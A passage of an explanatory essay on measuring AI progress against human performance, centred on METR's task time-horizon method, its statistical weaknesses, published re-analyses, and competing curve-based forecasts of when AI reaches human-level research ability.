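In draughts, the best human players are much closer to perfect play. Tinsley lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. In 2007 Chinook's creators proved that neither side can force a win from the starting position, so even a perfect program can only draw with a person who makes no mistakes. A chart of results against Tinsley could have looked like curve C, with AI approaching the human level and never clearly passing it, because Tinsley was already close to perfect.

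### What games share with other work

Games suited AI mainly because a program can easily get a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three days of training, and the rules gave a definite result for each one. Computer programming and formal mathematics offer much of the same advantage, since software can run a program's tests or check a proof in seconds. A company that changes its strategy, by contrast, may wait years for the result and never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

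Games also make the human line unusually easy to draw. The rules of chess have been stable for centuries, as Adrien (2024) points out, and thousands of people play rated games for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody keeps comparable ratings for nurses or lawyers, so a yearly chart of their work would need paid participants and judges who agree on what a good result is.

Chess also covers very little of what people mean by intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its victory in 1997 did not help anyone predict when a machine would be able to explain the rules to a child.

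## Measuring AI by how long the task takes a person

Programmers have no ratings like those in chess, so METR, the group behind the studies of AI-assisted developers, has run its own tests of them. It times the programmers it recruits instead of scoring them, and measures AI in units of their working time.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours.

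| Human time | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file that contains a list of commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

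METR times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks. It takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count, and is usually much shorter than the human time.

The next step is to fit a curve. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

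ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the task length doubles, it falls by β. At even odds it is zero, so the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon, is

t₅₀ = 2^(α ÷ β).

Suppose a model makes 26 attempts at each of five task lengths. A curve with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 fits these invented results almost perfectly:

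| Human time | Successes out of 26 | Log-odds on the curve | Chance on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 24 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 20 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 13 | 0 | 50% |
| 4.3 hours | 6 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours | 2 | −2.4 | 8% |

Since 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6 and 2⁶ = 64, the model's time horizon is 64 minutes. The curve reaches 80% at 13 minutes, about a fifth of that. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for real models.

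If a later model has the same β and twice the time horizon, its odds of success are 1.8 times as high at every task length. Its success rate on 64-minute tasks is 65% instead of 50%. A doubling on METR's chart can therefore come from a fairly modest gain in reliability.

Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the time horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the earlier steps don't build steady growth into the result.

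A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks, but it can probably solve some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

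The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which makes the 80% time horizon less reliable than it looks. Suppose an improved version of the model in the table gets 10 and 8 successes on the two longest tasks instead of 6 and 2, and the same results on the others. Refitting the curve doubles the 50% time horizon to about 130 minutes but lowers the 80% time horizon from 13 minutes to 11. The new successes flatten the whole curve, including the part for short tasks, where the results haven't changed. METR (2026) acknowledged this flaw in a January list of the method's limits. It would prefer a more flexible curve but has too few tasks to fit one with many more adjustable numbers.

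### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth may have sped up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the time horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

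Progress has been faster since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The time horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the 20 months between the two reports. That is five doublings, or one every four months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached only about six hours. This is a rough check, because the tasks changed between the reports. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 167 hours around September 2027.

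In January 2026, when the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the January median, although harder tasks may have held it down.

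Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the *confidence interval*, the range that METR considers plausible, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By then the best models were solving most of the tasks, and too few long tasks remained to distinguish a very good model from an excellent one. METR therefore sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It has more confidence in the slope, because time horizons have grown so much since 2019 that an error of this size at one end hardly changes it.

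The November update also includes tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on these. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks like these.

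One reason for the difference is that companies train models by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when a program can check the result, as in board games. A program can also check the results of an automatically marked test, so companies can train models on very similar problems. METR says that to avoid overstating real-world ability, it would need to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

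### People as the ruler

Liu and Shi planned a chart with one line for AI and one for people. METR's chart plots only AI, with no human line for it to cross. Its vertical axis measures tasks by how long they take people. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The chart doesn't show whether people succeed more often than that.

Because people are the ruler, a slower group of people makes AI look better. Suppose every task took people k times as long. Since

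log₂(kt) = log₂ k + log₂ t,

the whole curve shifts to the right and every model's time horizon is multiplied by k. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Any error that affects all the human times equally therefore changes the time horizons and leaves the doubling time alone.

METR's first choice in measuring task length was to time only successful attempts. For the 2025 paper, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. If two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours and a third gives up, METR ignores the third and takes the geometric mean of the other two, √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If the third person would have finished after 20 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be 6.8 hours. Leaving out the failures makes the task seem shorter, which lowers AI's time horizon.

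METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That justifies dropping some of the failures, but probably not all. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. The type of average matters too. The ordinary mean of 2 and 8 hours is 5 hours, while the geometric mean is 4. METR uses geometric means and estimates that switching to ordinary means would raise its task lengths by about 25% on average.

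Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead. The longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models, are the least likely to have measured times. In the version of the test introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates (METR, 2026).

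Errors in such guesses may not change the long-run trend much. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, or about 17 doublings. If the estimates are correct for the shortest tasks but gradually drift to twice the true length for the longest, the error is one doubling in 17, which distorts the growth rate by about 6%.

The same error can distort estimates of recent growth much more. If it built up entirely between tasks of 4 and 32 hours, three apparent doublings would really be two, and AI would seem to be improving 50% faster over that range than it was. METR credits its staff member Tom Cunningham with pointing out that wrong estimates for long tasks could exaggerate or hide an acceleration in 2025.

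### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's recruits were skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they had never seen the tasks before. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

Knowing the project seems to affect how long a task takes much more than general skill does. Kwa and colleagues gave a small number of real tasks from METR's own software to both contractors and the *maintainers*, the people who regularly look after the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer may remember a similar bug, know which file to open and have a good idea of how thorough a fix the organization wants.

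A repair that takes the maintainer half an hour might take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours. AI models did about as well on these jobs as their time horizons predicted when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times. This makes sense, since a model given only written instructions is in much the same position as a contractor. Comparing METR's figure with the time an experienced employee takes to do a job is therefore a poor way to judge whether AI can take over that job.

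The difference may also have affected a check of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its human times are people's estimates of how long the work would take someone who already knew the code. Time horizons also grew exponentially on these problems, but with an even shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have been especially low for the easier problems. If so, early models' time horizons would be too short and the trend line too steep.

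### How much the re-analyses change

ErnestScribbler's check of November 2026 treats the human times as uncertain measurements and carries that uncertainty through to AI's time horizons. METR's own calculation treats each time as exactly known, even when it comes from very few people or from a guess. The results of the check were:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | Changes by less than 10% in every version |
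| Confidence intervals for time horizons | 14% wider |
| Time horizons, if the human times are off by as much as people typically differ | 2.3 times as long or as short |

With an error of up to a factor of 2.3, a time horizon estimated at 27 hours could be between about 12 and 62 hours. The error is smaller in calendar time, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take AI about eight months at the 2025 pace and just over four months at the November 2026 pace. The faster AI improves, the less such an error changes the date at which it reaches a given level.

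ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner. The human times would then be overstated more for short tasks than for long ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

METR (2026) reported in March that it had wrongly applied *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR warned that the results depend more and more on choices about how to fit the curve as models solve nearly all the tasks.

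The curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. But Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a person barely helps predict whether AI can do it.

This changes the time horizons of some models considerably. If a model solves just over half of the tasks in this range, whether they take people 3 minutes or 25, a slightly better or worse success rate could move its 50% point from one end of the range to the other. For six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

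The overall trend also holds, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the two lines were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They suggest that METR's original method may in effect be measuring ability, and that its results remain useful even where "time horizon" is the wrong name for them.

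A commenter in the forum discussion *how to game the metr plot* says that the trend does not depend on METR's particular S-shaped curve, because many other curves relating success to task length also give exponential growth. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four different shapes for the trend over time that fit the data equally well.

Nguyen and Fithian's result is more worrying for the future. The longest tasks in the data take a person 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between, say, 50 and 500 hours, AI could go from 50-hour to 500-hour tasks in one or two releases, and the chart would show a tenfold leap. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the line on the chart could become nearly flat while the models kept improving.

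### Putting the human line back

The chart could show a crossing if it also used people's success rates. One person who proposed this argues in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that METR's fixed 50% success threshold probably understates how fast AI is approaching human level on software tasks. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks. If only 30% of skilled people can complete a 200-hour project, a model that completes it 40% of the time is already ahead of them, even though the project lies beyond its 50% time horizon.

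The alternative is to find the task length at which the model and people succeed equally often. Let x be log₂ of the human time in minutes. Suppose people's log-odds of success are 2.0 − 0.2x, which means that they complete 69% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 17-hour tasks. The model from the earlier example has log-odds of 3.6 − 0.6x. The two are equal when

x = (3.6 − 2.0) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 4,

which is 16 minutes. The model is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. If later models have the same α but a smaller β, because their success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer, the two measures soon diverge:

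| β of the model | 50% time horizon | Matches people on tasks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 0.4 | 8.5 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 0.3 | 68 hours | 1,092 hours |
| 0.2 | 4,369 hours | Any length |

In the last row, the model's success rate falls at the same rate as people's but starts higher, so the model stays ahead however long the task is. Its 50% time horizon is still finite, so METR's chart would not show that anything had changed. Shortly before the two slopes become equal, the new measure gives absurdly large numbers, because its formula divides by the tiny difference between them. This is presumably where the 444 billion minutes in the discussion's title comes from, which is more than 800,000 years. The number has no practical meaning, but it suggests that the two curves have become almost parallel.

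The same contributor estimated that AI would reach human level by this measure in early 2026 with METR's existing human results, and in late 2026 with a stronger human group. The contributor didn't consider the existing results good enough to give an accurate date, and the counts in the 2025 paper support this judgment. People succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks but only 51% at the longer ones. If many of those failures had nothing to do with the task, as METR believes, the human curve is too low and AI will seem to reach human level earlier than it does.

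By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. This fits the later of the two estimates and is direct evidence of a crossing for those people on those tasks. The models did poorly on judgement tasks, so those tasks would need a second human curve. That curve would be hard to draw because somebody has to decide what counts as success when a person designs an evaluation or grades an argument.

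### Are the tasks like real work?

Each of METR's tasks comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and can be done without knowing much about a larger project. Few jobs consist of tasks like these. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin disputes the realism of the tasks and the common conclusion from the chart that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

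In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that holds for real work, unrealistic tasks make AI look more capable than it is on any given date but don't change the doubling time.

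*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) then applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Those for computer tasks that rely on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at making out what was on the screen. Physical work was harder still, and METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

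Supporters of the METR chart cite such comparisons as evidence that the trend is general. Witkin replies in Transformer that the tests' agreement proves little because the others share METR's weaknesses. Many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. This is a good objection, because tests made up of tidy, checkable problems could all show the same trend even if it didn't hold for other kinds of work.

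For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically useful tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. METR still doesn't know why. If long jobs are no harder for AI than short ones, a time horizon for that kind of work is meaningless.

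Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct test of realism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI with extrapolations of METR's trend. The extrapolations use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate time horizons for models that METR has not tested. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, they give an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal research work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

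Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. In November, METR's highest 50% time horizon was 27 hours. If 80% time horizons are still about five times shorter, the highest would be a little over 5 hours, or about 27 times OpenAI's estimate. Part of the remaining gap could come from the difference between contractors and maintainers. If OpenAI's estimate reflects how long its own experienced staff would take, the factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers would reduce the ratio from 27 to between 1.5 and 5.

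An 80% target is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do as described. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague to complete, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. If more than 20% are like this, no model, however capable, can reach 80%, so it has no 80% time horizon.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference between contractors and employees, or a constant share of impossible requests, can't explain a gap that keeps widening. Four months is a short period, and staff may have started giving stronger models harder work. But if the gap kept growing for another year, it would undermine the best defence of METR's chart, which is that the realism of the tasks affects the trend's level but not its slope.

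### Reading the number

METR cautions that an employer can't assume it can hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon. Half of the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail, and someone has to check the work to find the failures. For work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, METR thinks AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using.

METR doesn't trust its method at success rates as high as 99%. The curve from the earlier example would give a model with a 64-minute time horizon a 99% success rate only on tasks of 19 seconds or less. But METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would fail those tasks and have a measured 99% time horizon of zero.

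Doubling the time horizon also does not double the share of work that AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each fix may take longer. If a person used to step in ten times during a project for six minutes each time, and now steps in five times for ten minutes each, the total falls only from 60 minutes to 50. To measure how much time AI saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.

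Time horizons become harder to interpret as they get longer. Most projects that last for months involve other people, but METR's tasks are self-contained and none includes a conversation with a person. A time horizon of three years might mean that a model can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or that it can do the whole project with no help. METR says its tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

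## Can the data tell one trajectory from another?

Liu and colleagues published two AI IQ scores for Google, 26.5 in 2014 and 47.28 in 2016. The test changed between those years, but suppose the scores are comparable. To estimate when Google will reach the 18-year-olds' score of 97, a forecaster can draw a straight line through the two points, an exponential curve (the same percentage growth every year) or an S-curve that levels off at 97.

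| Year | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve capped at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 2016 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| 2018 | 68.1 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| 2020 | 88.8 | 150.5 | 83.3 |
| Reaches 97 | Late 2020 | Mid-2018 | Never |

All three fit the two points exactly because each has two adjustable numbers. The capped curve is a simple version of curve C, with the human line flat at 97. Raising the cap to 100, the top of the scale, changes the predicted crossing from "never" to late 2023.

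A third test in 2018 could have ruled out the exponential but could not have separated the straight line from the S-curve. Those two were then less than half a point apart, a smaller gap than the value of any single question on the 2014 test.

### How long a ceiling stays hidden

The usual formula for an S-curve is

L(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − m) ÷ w)),

where K is the ceiling, m is the date when growth is fastest and w sets the speed. Long before m, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = K × e^((t − m) ÷ w). The two are related at every date by

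L(t) = E(t) × (1 − L(t) ÷ K).

In words, the S-curve equals its early exponential times one minus the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. This example has a ceiling of 100 and early growth that doubles every four months:

| Date | Early exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the midpoint | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.5% |
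| 12 months before | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 4 months before | 50 | 33.3 | 33% |
| Midpoint | 100 | 50 | 50% |

If each measurement can be off by 30%, a single score cannot show that growth has a ceiling until about five months before the midpoint. Averaging several scores reduces random error, but the forecaster also has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 4.2 months instead of every 4 passes through the S-curve's first two points in the table, so a small error in the estimated growth rate can hide the bend.

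Time horizons are much less precise than that. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3 hours, which is 56% lower. A single estimate this imprecise could not reveal a ceiling on time horizons until AI was more than halfway to it.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) looked for the bend in the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950. They fitted a sum of S-curves to these data, one for each wave of AI technology, and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation.

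Their data ended in 2023, just before the supposed peak, and counts of systems and papers do not measure ability. They also report that an S-curve fits the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential does. That is weak evidence, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the S-curve, with an extra number to adjust, can always fit at least as well. The exception for a fundamental innovation weakens the forecast further, since a new wave would add another S-curve to the sum.

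### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tests four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time on the best-known data, METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. Moss first fitted an item response model to these results. Unlike METR's method, this model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Ability in the model corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability grows in a straight line, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

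| Ability over time | Time horizon | Average date for one-month tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Doubles at a steady pace | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Quadratic | Doubles faster and faster | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | None |

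Moss compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to pick one. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the gap between the straight line and the quadratic grows to two and a half years, from December 2029 to July 2032. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

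It is unsurprising that a line and a saturating curve fit equally well. Between 27% and 73% of its full height, an S-curve deviates from a straight line by no more than 2% of that height. A forecaster with data only from that stretch would see steady progress.

METR staff replied in the comments that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. They expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and found that their scores were even closer together. The longer series has a visible kink around 2024, which no single smooth curve follows well.

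The other disagreement was about the level of the time horizons. Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they described a task of typical difficulty and ignored unusually hard ones. METR staff answered that their method pools all tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, and Moss withdrew that description of the method. METR's figure for what was probably Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

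A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and it gave 80% time horizons twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. They suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the guessed human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make its results for random tasks too pessimistic. That seems likely, because many of the long tasks have no measured times. Moss thought the whole issue would shift the forecasts by about a year at most, but on the straight line it moves the 80% date for one-month tasks by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

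Moss's straight line doubles the time horizon every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028. Counting back at that pace gives a time horizon of about 3 hours in November 2025 if "one month" means a calendar month of 730 hours, but only 42 minutes if it means METR's 167 working hours. The best model in November 2025 had a time horizon of about five hours, so Moss almost certainly meant a calendar month.

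On that basis, the straight line gives about 21 hours for November 2026. A quadratic that passes through Moss's two dates and starts near 4 hours in November 2025 gives roughly 40. METR's actual figure was up to 27 hours, between the two. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly below the straight line's 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This favours the accelerating curves a little, but the doubling time comes from a different set of tasks. The saturating curve is also still possible, because its ceiling is somewhere below a month.

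### Did AI speed up in 2024?

The kink in METR's data is the main evidence for the claim that AI progress has accelerated. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with the one in its January update. The doubling time was about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three for those from 2025 alone. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, and at three and a half months it grows about tenfold.

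Similarly, the slope of Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step. Two measures from different organisations therefore seem to confirm each other.

Lewis argues that they may instead share a flaw. By the index's own estimates, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Tests with many steps naturally separate models more sharply. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97% to 99%, its score rises by 2 points each time on one-step tasks, but from 36% to 54% to 82% on 20-step tasks.

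METR's chart has a similar join. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single actions that take seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. The raw score starts rising faster at about the point where models already succeed at the short tasks and begin to succeed at the long ones, so the ability behind the scores could have grown steadily throughout.

Lewis also uses WeirdML as a rough control. It is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, and it shows no acceleration in 2024. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, and one benchmark is a weak control.

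A simple calculation suggests that the effect could explain only part of the change in Epoch AI's index. The index already allows for differences in sharpness between benchmarks, but its method pulls the sharpness estimates towards one another. Lewis finds that, without this pull, newer benchmarks are about twice as sharp as older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index allows for 1.5, it overstates recent gains by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. Since the index's slope doubled, a real speed-up of about 1.5 times would remain.

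Splitting the index by company gives a further check. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's line became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's steepened by a similar amount only in late 2025. If newer tests had simply stretched the scale, both lines should have bent at the same time. But Lewis also suggests that the new tests favoured reasoning, which OpenAI's models were the first to do well. The difference in timing fits both this explanation and a real improvement in OpenAI's models.

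If anything, the uneven time scale that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks makes the acceleration look more real. Going from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks required little extra ability, so time horizons should have grown unusually fast while models were in that range. On the seven-month trend, the best models were in it from about mid-2022 to late 2024. Growth should have slowed after that, but METR found that it sped up.

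It is clearer that the trend changed than when it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, the doubling time changed little in 2024. In METR's January update, which uses more tasks, the change comes a year earlier.

The apparent trend also depends on the success threshold. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% success but close to a straight line at 80%. One read the 80% chart as a return to the slower pace. With so few models, both readings are possible.

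### A second break, in 2026

OpenAI has since published a measure that involves no tasks, called *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

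The factor of seven depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten. It also reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index bends at the 2026 break. So the loss shows the 2026 break but not the 2024 one, which appears in the capability index.

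This is possible because the two measure different things. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss. METR researchers add that some models make better use of long written answers, which can raise benchmark scores without improving text prediction.

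A steeper line after February 2026 also does not have to mean that progress will stay fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had trouble scaling up the first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The faster progress would then be a one-time catch-up. A few months of data after the break are not enough to distinguish this from a lasting change in pace, but another year of data should be, because the catch-up would end.

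### How an assumed shape becomes a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has to choose a shape to make its predictions. Its model of early 2026 extrapolated METR's time horizons and let each doubling be easier or harder than the last. Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and the first takes T months. Then n doublings take

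T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

months when d is not 1. If d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T ÷ (1 − d) months, and the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With T at four months:

| d | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | Infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 40 months | Never |
| 0.92 | 11.1 months | 28.3 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 10.3 months | 21.4 months | 26.7 months |

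After three doublings the curves are less than two months apart, which is far too close for METR's data to separate them, yet they produce very different forecasts. In the project's model, d applies to computing power adjusted for better methods rather than to time, but the effect is just as large. Changing d from its default of 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a 2027 arrival, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved the forecast from December 2027 to November 2034.

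The argument for a d below 1 is that AI will eventually complete any task people can, however long, more than 80% of the time. Its 80% time horizon will then be infinite, which it can never become by doubling at a steady pace. The argument's weak point is its assumption about very long tasks. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake for every minute of human work in a task, it will complete half of all 115-hour tasks. Halving the error rate will double its time horizon, but the time horizon will stay finite unless the error rate reaches zero. Even if the argument is right about the distant future, it doesn't establish when doublings will start to speed up.

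Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that disagreement about the curve's shape leads to "vastly different predictions", and that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This makes the endpoint clearer, but they still have to assume a curve. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend.

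In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods side by side in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to predict the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect on research | February 2027 |
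| Straight line through recent progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about 16 months of each other, but the forecasters chose all the methods and the evidence overlaps. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it assumes that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Three of the four methods extend a simple trend beyond the data, and the fourth adds a theory about how the trend will bend.

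### Forecasts and outcomes

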